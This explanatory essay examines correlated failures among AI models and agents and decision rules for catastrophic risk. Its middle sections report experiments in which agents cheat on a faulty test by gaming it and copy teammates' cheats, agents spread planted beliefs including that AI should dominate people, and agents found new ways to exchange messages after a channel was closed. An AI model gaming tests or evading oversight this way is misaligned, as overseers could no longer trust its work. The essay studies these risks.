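A monoculture is a group of users who all rely on the same model, program or supplier, and so share its flaws. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a monoculture can be harmful even if nothing breaks. They considered companies that hire from the same pool of applicants. A shared algorithm may judge applicants more accurately than any one company's staff, but when every company uses it, nobody gets a second opinion. The companies can end up with worse employees overall than if each had used its own less accurate judgment.

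A group of independent reviewers can be right more often than a group of individually more accurate reviewers who all make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers are each right 85 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority decision will be right about 94 percent of the time. Three copies of a reviewer that is right 90 percent of the time will together be right only 90 percent of the time if they always agree.

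Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using a mix of them reduces the risk of failing together. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

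In one odd case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer both failed about 22 percent of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

These results probably overstate the problem, for two reasons. Test writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so people who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same answer, and the study did not compare the models with people. Answer keys also contain mistakes. If two good models both give the correct answer to a question with a faulty key, the method records a shared error, which may help explain why the most accurate models seemed to share so many errors.

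The 60 percent figure measures how often two models agree when both have failed. It leaves out how often they fail on the same question, so it is also not a beta. Three safeguards in a row fail if they all miss a dangerous action, whether or not they miss it for the same reason.

When Kim and colleagues had a model grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Using one model to check another can therefore miss the errors they share.

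They also simulated a job market with 20 employers. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its own randomly chosen model ranked highest. If the employers had each chosen independently at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews. In the simulation, about 20 percent received none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and careful human employers would have rejected them too. The simulation therefore shows that the models agree, but not how much of that agreement is mistaken.

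The evidence from creative writing is weaker still. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models, asked 50 times each for a metaphor involving time, gave answers in two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. About 80 percent of the answers mentioned a river and 14 percent a weaver. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

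Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to how *Artificial Hivemind* measured similarity. The paper treated two answers as alike if their similarity score exceeded 0.8, and compared them with answers to unrelated questions, which naturally score near zero. But 20 to 32 percent of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question also exceeded 0.8. The original answers still exceeded it two to three times as often, so some effect remains. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hive mind, but this does not show that there isn't one.

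Their correction is only partly reassuring, since a pool with one dominant answer can be more uniform than a pool with two. People may also favor the river metaphor, but neither paper collected their answers. Because a dull metaphor is not a failure, the experiments on shared errors are much more relevant to safety. They suggest that buying models from several companies gives less protection than the number of companies implies.

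### Whether failures spread between agents

Hammond and colleagues warned in a 2025 catalogue that errors could spread through networks of agents, and researchers have since tested this on a much larger scale. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. He recorded the experiments' designs and his predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the fault.

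Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. This early cheating is closer to a common-cause failure than to a cascade, because every agent read the same sentence.

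Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. The agents seem to have learned from a teammate's cheat both that cheating was allowed and how to do it. A rejection shows that cheating isn't allowed, but other agents can still see the method.

Vaid tested how far cheating would spread in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. If every act of cheating had been caused by one in the previous round, m would have been about 1.4, well above the critical value of 1 and five times the average for the electricity grid.

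But much of the early cheating cannot have come from the planted agent, which had only six neighbours. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours did. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the file was empty. This suggests that seeing honest teammates fail led some agents to cheat. The faulty test affected all the agents at once, as the storm affected the power lines.

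On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so m, whatever its value was on the first problem, was evidently not a fixed property of the model, the network or the agents. On the first problem, cheating reached only 12 percent where honest agents posted warnings.

The choice of model mattered even more. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. When Vaid gave 84 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same chance to cheat, all of them reported the faulty test and none cheated. But another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so Anthropic's models aren't generally immune. Vaid's result suggests that a mixed team could slow a cascade, if somebody knew in advance which models would resist.

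Ideas can spread in a similar way. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six programming agents a belief and instructions to spread it, which they had refined over many rounds to find the most contagious wording. In one run, agents assigned to write software took up the cause of whales and started a project on underwater sound. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones. The belief that AI should dominate people took hold among agents running on three of the models tested but not on three others. A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all infection, and the researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

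Groups of agents can also switch from one convention to another. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes experiments by Ashery and colleagues in which pairs of agents repeatedly chose names and were rewarded if they matched. The whole group eventually settled on one name. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name, to see how many it would take to make the group switch. For one version of Meta's Llama model, 2 percent was enough, while an older version required as many as 67 percent.

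Choosing a name is harmless, and those models are now old. But if the tipping point can differ so much between versions of one model, a company that updates its agents may unknowingly change how easily they sway one another.

### A simulated market of AI advisers

Researchers have worked out the consequences of shared models in most detail in finance. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that adding agents does not dilute the risk from a shared model, because each new agent has the same flaws. They conclude that regulators must limit dependence on any single model beforehand, since later monitoring cannot remove the shared part of the risk. Their argument is purely mathematical, and their numbers are illustrative.

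A simulation in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) partly contradicts this. In it, AI agents manage savings for many clients in a market based on the real returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. Kohli assumed that the agents' models are as concentrated among providers as chatbots are in general. One provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.

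Kohli first asked how many independent investors such a crowd is equivalent to. When the number of clients is very large, the answer is 1 divided by the average correlation between two clients' views. He assumed that 40 percent of the variation in an agent's views comes from the client's own circumstances. Of the remaining 60 percent, 48 percent is common to all models and 52 percent is specific to a provider. The probability that two randomly chosen clients share a provider is 0.66. The average correlation is therefore 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or about 0.49, so millions of clients are equivalent to about two independent investors. Even with an unlimited number of providers, the figure would rise only to 3.5, because the models would still have much in common.

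In Kohli's simulation, replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed the worst market-wide selling by 0.2 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. The agents' opinions were mostly about which shares to prefer, so they sold one company's shares to buy another's. Agents who shared opinions crowded into the same shares but did not leave the market.

The market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut a client's holdings when prices became volatile or when losses passed 15 percent. All the agents reacted to the same volatility, so they sold at the same time. When Kohli varied the thresholds, spread the sales over five days and capped the agents' share of trading, the worst selling fell by 63 percent.

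Concentration did matter when one provider made a mistake. Kohli gave the agents of a single provider a falsely gloomy reading of the news for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05 percent when that provider served about 80 percent of clients, and by 0.19 percent when it served 10 percent. When every provider received the same false news, having more providers made no difference. So Nagaraj and Lee's advice protects against a flaw in one company's model, but not against bad information that reaches all the models or rules that make everyone sell at once.

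The simulation also contains a cascade, since selling lowers prices and lower prices cause more selling. If each fall in price is a fraction κ of the one before, the total fall is 1/(1 − κ) times the first, the same formula as for the grid. The estimated κ was small, reaching only 0.06 even in an extreme version where every agent followed the selling rules. That would make a fall about 6 percent larger. Agents in this market sell together mainly because they react to the same signal, and much less because they react to one another.

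When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with AI agents managing a tenth of the market, the largest fall was about 8.6 percentage points deeper than without them. In a replay of 2008, the market's lowest point was slightly higher with the agents, because they sold early and bought back before the end. The agents therefore seem more dangerous in fast crashes than in slow ones.

Kohli's agents are simple programs that follow rules, and he only assumes that language models would have correlated views. In a European Central Bank working paper, Kazinnik (2026) studied investors run by actual language models deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. The language models held varied beliefs, which made them less likely to act together. Programs that used Q-learning coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Different kinds of AI investors therefore behave differently,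 and the older, simpler kind may be worse for stability.

### What AI inherits and what it adds

AI systems share two weaknesses with earlier networks. The selling rules in Kohli's simulation predate language models. In October 1987, institutions managed between $60 billion and $90 billion with formulas that sold shares as prices fell, and the formulas contributed to that month's crash. The 2024 outage likewise shows that ordinary software can leave millions of computers dependent on one supplier.

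Trading programs were already fast in 2010, so speed is not very new either. AI mainly speeds up work that people used to do slowly. Kohli's agents check every client daily and trade at once. Their worst selling was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of an automated adviser that made the same judgments but reviewed each client once a month, although the margins of error were wide. The slower adviser was safer partly because it reviewed different clients on different days.

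A bigger change is that many products can now rely on the same model's judgment. CrowdStrike's flaw could affect only computers with its program installed, and the company could list its customers, but a flaw in a language model can turn up in unrelated products. It may also be harder to notice, because a plausible wrong answer looks like any other answer, while millions of crashed computers attract attention within minutes.

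People share judgments too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and rating agencies in many countries relied on similar assumptions about American house prices. But they had different staff, and a few investors bet against those assumptions. Nobody knows whether AI models from rival companies disagree as usefully as those investors did, and the work on correlated errors gives some reason to doubt it.

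The grid has no close equivalent to open-ended action. After OpenAI closed off one way for its agents to leave messages, they found another, whereas a damaged power line doesn't develop a new way to pass on its overload once engineers disconnect it. If agents can get around the barriers that keep m low, a value of m measured last month may be of little use today.

Unlike power lines, agents can also lower m by reporting problems and warning each other. The 84 Claude agents in Vaid's experiment told people what was wrong with the test, and warnings from honest agents sharply reduced cheating among their neighbours.

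It is therefore reasonable to expect AI agents built on a few models to fail together more often than the varied groups of people they replace. There is much less reason to expect them to fail together more often than power grids or automated markets. Utilities have measured m over many years, and reactor operators have estimated their shared failures from real equipment, but the evidence so far for AI agents in ordinary use comes mostly from experiments and simulations.

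### How far laboratory groups resemble deployed ones

Vaid's teams resemble some real ones, since companies have agents write software in shared files and use automatic tests to decide what to accept. But every problem in his main experiments had a faulty test, while most tests at a competent company are presumably sound. He also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents in a team usually ran on one model and worked on the same problem. Real teams may divide a project into different tasks, which would leave each agent with fewer cheats to copy directly.

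Laboratory results could also understate the danger. Vaid's agents had five tools and at most 20 actions, and worked on private copies of the task. Deployed agents may run for days with access to real systems and a shared memory that outlasts any single agent. When Vaid had a fresh agent take over with only its predecessor's notes, the habit of cheating largely disappeared. It remains unclear whether the habit would persist in a memory that hundreds of agents write to.

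The attack on Hugging Face falls between an experiment and ordinary use. Nobody planted the first bad idea, but a customer-service department would not normally give impossible tasks to an experimental model trained to persist and collaborate. The attack is therefore good evidence that agents can fail together outside a controlled experiment, but it is little help in estimating how often they will.

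The largest gap is in testing groups that mix different companies' agents, since SIPRI notes that no framework requires or enables laboratories to test how their agents behave together. These groups might be safer because their models share fewer flaws, or more dangerous because nobody is responsible for the whole group.

Better measurements are possible. Dobson and colleagues needed little more than the time, place and recorded cause of each outage, which utilities collect routinely. An AI company could group its agents' failures in the same way to estimate m. It could then rerun some of the agents in isolation to see how much of m came from shared causes.

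## Whether an unprecedented risk calls for a different decision rule

Measuring how often AI agents fail together would take years, and in the meantime governments and companies have to decide which systems to release. For bridges, medicines and power stations, they usually weigh expected costs against expected benefits. Some economists and risk theorists think this decision rule fails for a catastrophe that has never happened.

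### What novelty adds

Novelty alone is a poor reason for caution. Two sellers' pricing programs once raised the price of a book about flies to $23 million, a failure neither seller had planned for, but it ended when somebody noticed. Asteroid strikes are an old danger, but a large one could still end civilisation. The first atomic test, in 1945, was unprecedented, yet physicists understood the relevant reactions well enough to conclude that it would not ignite the atmosphere. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that people have tended to manage risks better when they know how the harm comes about, even if the technology is new.

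The better reasons for caution are that a harm may be irreversible, that it may affect everyone, and that its odds may be unknown. Unknown odds are the reason most closely related to novelty, because a new technology has a short track record. Old technologies can cause irreversible or worldwide harm as easily as new ones.

### Weighing costs against benefits

In cost-benefit analysis, an official lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose a $30 million wall would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion flood from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The wall would prevent an average of $9 million of damage a year (0.009 × $1 billion), so it would pay for itself in under four years, ignoring interest.

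Multiplying the size of a possible harm by its probability already gives weight to unlikely disasters. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for the principle that the bigger the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously, and applies the principle to AI. The principle follows from the multiplication, since a harm 1,000 times as large justifies the same spending at a thousandth of the probability, without any special rule for catastrophes.

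But the official needs a probability and a value for every outcome, and may have neither for an unprecedented catastrophe. The method also works best for a society that makes many such decisions and survives the ones that go badly. If one flood wall wastes money, savings from the others can make up for it.

### Ruin and repetition

A gambler who stakes everything on each bet shows how maximizing expected value can go wrong. Suppose each bet has a 60 percent chance of doubling the gambler's money and a 40 percent chance of losing it all. Each bet raises the expected total by 20 percent, so after ten bets the expected total is 6.2 times the original stake. But that average comes entirely from the 0.6 percent of gamblers who win all ten bets, while the rest lose everything and can't play again.

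Taleb wants a separate rule for risks of this kind. It is a version of the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before there is proof that it will occur. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose a stricter but narrower version, which forbids an action until its supporters show with near-certainty that it is safe. It applies only where the harm could be ruin on the scale of a whole society or the planet, such as human extinction. They accept ordinary risk management for everything else.

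Their main argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. If the chance of ruin is 1 percent a year, the chance of ruin within a century is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A society that takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times faces about the same chance. Each risk may look reasonable on its own, and whoever accepts the first has no obvious reason to refuse the next.

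The argument assumes that the risk doesn't fall quickly over time. If it started at 1 percent and halved every year, the total chance of ruin would be only about 2 percent, however long society lasted. For AI, it therefore matters whether developers learn to control their systems faster than the systems become more dangerous.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever and so does infinite harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This argument is too strong, because it would forbid an action that was certain to save a billion lives if the action also had a one in a trillion chance of causing extinction. They reply that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations. That reply helps with old activities but not with new ones, which have no such record. In their version of the rule, novelty therefore does count against a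 technology, because supporters of a new technology have little evidence that it is safe.

Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to technologies whose harm could spread everywhere. They think scientists can judge this from how a system is connected, without knowing exactly what would go wrong. They leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because even a bad accident does local damage that engineers have studied extensively. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops because the crops' genes can spread to wild plants and farmers grow a few varieties over vast areas. By 2014, almost 90 percent of American corn was genetically modified.

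The crop example shows a weakness in the test. A harm must spread to ruin a whole society, but many things spread without ruining anything. Taleb and colleagues show that modified genes could travel, but they don't describe a plausible way for those genes to end civilisation. If the same test were applied to AI, a hospital's sepsis program would pass because its mistakes stay in the hospital, and a system that can copy itself to other computers would fail. A widely used chatbot would also fail, even though the errors it spreads to a billion people may be trivial.

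### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion using cost-benefit analysis. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much people today should give up to guarantee their descendants one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. An extra unit is worth more to poor people than to rich ones, so the answer depends on how poor the descendants might be.

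Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's. On a standard assumption, the value of an extra unit is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk and is often about 2. If consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is now. The amount people should be willing to give up is

E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)],

where E stands for the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability, and β reduces the result because people care less about the distant future.

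Weitzman proved that this average can be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. Deeper collapses are less likely, but an extra unit of consumption is worth more in them, so the average depends on whether the probability falls faster than the value rises. If the size of possible collapses follows a bell curve whose width is known, the probability falls fast enough to keep the average finite. But people have to estimate the width for climate change from a limited number of observations, which include few or no catastrophes. Allowing for uncertainty about the width turns the bell curve into a distribution with a heavy tail, however many observations there are, and the average becomes infinite.

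The table gives an example with η = 2. The depth of a collapse, x, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption falls. The last two columns show the value of an extra unit of consumption multiplied by a probability proportional to x^(−3), which has a very heavy tail, or to x^(−10), which has a lighter one. Values can be compared only within a column.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Contribution with x^(−3) | Contribution with x^(−10) |
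|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 8 | 0.024 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 102 | 0.0023 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 3,000 | 0.0040 |
| 1/1 million | 1 trillion | 380 million | 3.9 |
| 1/1 billion | 1 million trillion | 110 trillion | 68,000 |

Both columns eventually grow without limit, as the theorem requires. But with the lighter tail, the contributions become large only when consumption falls to around a millionth of today's level, and people would starve long before that.

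Weitzman knew that the infinity was artificial and removed it by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He estimated that level from the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from how much money people accept in return for small risks of death. If the value is 100 times yearly consumption, a typical person would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying for an extra 1 percent of a year's consumption. In his formula, this puts the minimum at about a hundredth of today's consumption. But he thought the value of a whole civilisation was presumably far higher, and a figure of 1,000 puts the minimum at about a thousandth. With the heavier tail, this makes the contribution at the minimum about 30 times as large, so the answer, though finite, depends heavily on a value that nobody knows.

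William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted the mathematics but not its general importance. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) credits Weitzman with an important point about the choice of probability distributions. But it argues that the theorem holds only when the distribution has a sufficiently heavy tail and people are extremely averse to the worst outcomes, so it does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman assumes societies would spend unlimited amounts to avoid a tiny risk of destruction. In fact, societies spend only modest sums on watching for asteroids.

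Nordhaus also thought the right amount to spend depends partly on whether society can use new knowledge to prevent the disaster, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*. Climate science gives this some support. Weitzman inferred from 22 studies that there was about a 5 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the very likely range for that warming at 2 to 5°C. Research had lowered the estimated chance of extreme warming, though 5°C would still be terrible.

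The dispute continues. The Intercept quotes the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern as saying that, faced with extreme risks, people cannot act as if they know the probabilities. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technical details. Those ideas hold up better than the theorem's infinite result. An analysis that leaves out the worst cases because they are speculative may leave out most of the expected loss, and more uncertainty about a catastrophe is usually a reason to worry more. Both points apply to AI, where nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the most extreme outcomes. But the theorem doesn't show that AI safety deserves unlimited spending, because that conclusion depends on conditions nobody has established for AI.

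### When every option is dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a different objection to precaution. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he rejects the strong version of the principle because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. A regulator who approves a drug too early may poison patients, but waiting may let others die of the disease. Some people died from the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, which were themselves a precaution.

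Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, add that regulation costs money and that poorer people die younger. They cite an estimate that, for a 45-year-old factory worker, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace. This comparison is easy to misuse, because richer people are healthier for several reasons and cancelling a safety rule might not raise the worker's pay by 15 percent, or at all.

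Sunstein's objection works well against the strong principle but not against the Rio version, which requires only cost-effective measures. He also accepts precaution in limited cases, writing in *Paralyzing Principle* that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance.

Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. A person who crosses a road risks one life, and an accident there doesn't spread to everybody else. Their rule is easy to apply if only one option could end in ruin, because it requires avoiding that option. But several options may carry a risk of ruin. Releasing a powerful AI system might cause a catastrophe, and so might holding it back, if it would have helped to stop a pandemic or if a less careful company would release its own system first. The objection then applies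 to ruin as well, and somebody still has to compare probabilities.

### Wildavsky's case for small trials

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that trying to prevent every harm makes society less safe. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two strategies. Under anticipation, a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them. Under resilience, society limits harms when they occur and recovers from them, whether or not anyone foresaw them.

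Anticipation requires officials to know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and good communications, that people can use against problems they didn't expect. Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that Wildavsky recommended anticipation only where people can both predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If either is missing, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation.

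He also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that the whole stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. When a restaurant goes bankrupt, its owner suffers, but other restaurants learn from the mistake. If the government rescued every restaurant, none would adapt, and a change in tastes could ruin them all. Wildavsky opposed "trial without error", the demand that inventors prove a new technology safe before anybody tries it, because people often discover the dangers only by using it.

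Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, defended this view in a letter to a magazine four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began. He did not think the accident refuted his claim that avoiding all risk is the greatest risk. The accident supports him in one respect, because the public came to little harm and the industry learned a great deal. But it was survivable largely because engineers had put the reactor inside a thick concrete containment building. They had done so before any commercial plant had melted its core, and without predicting which valve would stick. The reactor at Chernobyl had no comparable building, and the accident there did terrible harm, though people also learned a great deal from it.

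Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society but says little about who receives which, although the people harmed by an error often aren't the ones who benefited from the trial. He argues that Wildavsky assumes companies will let others learn from their mistakes, but both companies and governments have often hidden them. He also points out that much of the improvement in health that Wildavsky credits to trial and error came from public agencies that monitored diseases and looked for hazards.

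### Whether society can survive the first failure

Wildavsky preferred resilience, which relies on learning from failure, but only where the first failures would be survivable. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, a 1978 article, he and Weiner wrote that where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover".

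In *Averting Catastrophe*, the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) describe when the condition fails. Some trials involve the whole planet from the start, some errors are irreversible, and some take decades to appear. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. There may also be too many trials to watch, as with the more than 60,000 chemicals then in commercial use in the United States. Morone and Woodhouse expected to find that American regulators had handled such dangers badly, but concluded that the regulators' methods were sensible. Regulators limited the possible damage in advance, assumed the worst where they were unsure, and tested for harm instead of waiting for it. Wildavsky might have called some of this anticipation, but it requires much less foresight than he thought anticipation did.

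The three views of AI risk disagree about whether AI meets his condition. People who regard AI accidents as ordinary expect dangerous behaviour to appear early and on a small scale. The attack on Hugging Face, which did limited damage, fits that expectation. But surviving an incident didn't guarantee learning from it, since OpenAI's repairs after a smaller incident had not stopped its agents from exchanging messages.

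The view that networks of agents fail in their own way raises a difficulty for the rule of sacrifice. Wildavsky wrote that backups work only if they fail independently. A thousand companies that all use the same model carry out one large trial, rather than the thousand small trials they would carry out if each tried a different program.

People who expect the worst harms to be unforeseen doubt that small failures teach the right lesson, since catastrophes may have different causes.

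These disagreements are partly about facts that people can investigate or change. A company can test a new model with 1,000 users before giving it to a million, which makes the first failure smaller as long as the model can't act outside the trial. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, draws on Wildavsky to argue that letting parts of a system face risks is essential, and that open-source AI should therefore be central to any safety strategy. Open models let many people look for flaws. But a company can't recall a published model, so a release meant as a small trial may become a large and irreversible one.

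### One decision under three rules

In hindsight, and arguably at the time, NASA should clearly have delayed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Dholakia and Elliott (2012) follow an earlier analysis in arguing that NASA should have preferred wrongly stopping the launch to wrongly going ahead, even if the chance of failure seemed remote. A delay would have had only minor drawbacks, and the launch killed seven people. Nearly any sensible decision rule leads to the same choice when the drawbacks of delay are that small, but the rules differ when the drawbacks are large.

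Suppose an official must decide when a company may release a powerful AI system. Releasing it now would bring society 20 units of benefit, and each year of delay reduces that benefit by 1 unit. A disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. One group of experts puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000, another puts it at 1 in 100, and nobody can tell which group is right. Each year of testing before release halves the chance. The table gives the expected value of release after each delay, which is the remaining benefit minus 1,000 times the chance of disaster.

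| Years of delay | Chance of disaster, pessimists | Value if optimists are right | Value if each group has equal weight | Value if pessimists are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | **20.0** | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 19.0 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 18.0 | **16.7** | 15.5 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 17.0 | 16.4 | **15.8** |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.4 |

An official who maximises expected value should release the system now if the optimists are right, after three years if the pessimists are right, and after two years if each group is equally likely to be right. Immediate release is best unless the pessimists have at least about a 20 percent chance of being right. The rule gives a precise answer only once the official has decided how much to trust each group, and nobody knows how to decide that.

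Under maximin, the official compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the least bad. The worst outcome of any release is disaster, however many years of testing come first, and refusing the system forever yields zero. The official would therefore never release it, even if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion, because maximin ignores probabilities. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from disaster as infinite, which leads to the same choice under expected value whenever the chance of disaster is above zero.

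A ruin constraint is a compromise in which the official first rules out every option with too high a chance of ruin, then picks the best of the rest. With a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 and the pessimists' estimate, the official should wait four years, a year longer than maximizing expected value would require on the same estimate. The ruin argument doesn't establish where the ceiling should be. The ceiling also has to cover the whole series of decisions, since 100 releases that each carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster carry a combined chance of about 9.5 percent.

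Maximin and the ruin constraint both depend on waiting being safe. Suppose instead that each year of delay carries a 0.2 percent chance that a less careful rival releases its own system and causes the same disaster, and that the rival gives up once the tested system is out. On the pessimists' estimate, the total chance of disaster is then 1 percent with immediate release, 0.7 percent after one year, 0.65 percent after two and about 0.73 percent after three. No option meets the ceiling of 1 in 1,000, so the constraint forbids them all, as Sunstein would predict. Maximin doesn't distinguish between them either, because every option might end in disaster. The official can still choose a two-year delay, which has the lowest chance of ruin, but only by estimating the probabilities that the stricter rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

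The example also assumes that the company or the government learns something during the delay. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) proposes that regulators pause a risky new technology while they organise experiments on its dangers and on ways to reduce them, and applies the idea to fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars. If nobody learned anything from testing in the original example, the chance of disaster would be the same after four years as on the first day, and there would be no reason for a temporary delay under any of the three rules. An official who maximised expected value would release the system at once, while one who followed maximin or applied the ruin constraint to the pessimists' estimate would never release it.

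## Which precautions the rival views recommend

A delay is useful only if somebody learns something during it. One easy way to learn is from other people's mistakes, but airlines had no system for sharing them until after a crash that the crew might have avoided had they known about another crew's experience.

### Incident reporting

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn TWA's.

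The US government started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before passing on the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but engines, navigation and training have improved too, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reports.

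All three views of AI risk give reasons to copy this reporting system. Reports can reveal dangers that nobody had listed. If agents from different companies harm one another, pooled reports may be the only way to learn how it happened. And people who think AI accidents are ordinary want AI companies to do what other dangerous industries do. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, list incident reporting among the policies that would help however AI develops. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common reporting protocols. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies report agent attacks publicly, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

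*Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) gives a good reason for making the reports public. CrowdStrike's customers had chosen to install the program that crashed their computers, but Hugging Face never agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's tests. Strangers who might be hurt next have no contract that entitles them to a warning.

The bargain that pilots get is harder to offer AI companies if they are also liable for what their agents do, as Kapoor and Narayanan want. A company that expects to pay for every incident it finds has a reason not to look very hard. Aviation partly avoids this problem by protecting the report while still letting the victims of a crash sue. Somebody also has to read the reports and act on them, which did not happen with Michelson's memo before Three Mile Island.

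### Automatic halts

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones fell by 22.6 percent. American exchanges then adopted circuit breakers, which pause all trading after a large fall. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent, and again if it falls by 13 percent. If it falls by 20 percent, the market closes for the day. After the Flash Crash of 2010, regulators added a rule for individual shares. If a share's price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

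The best evidence for trading halts comes from the Flash Crash. The fall was too small to trip the market-wide circuit breakers of the time, but a futures exchange's own safeguard stopped trading there for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon afterwards, apparently because buyers had time to return.

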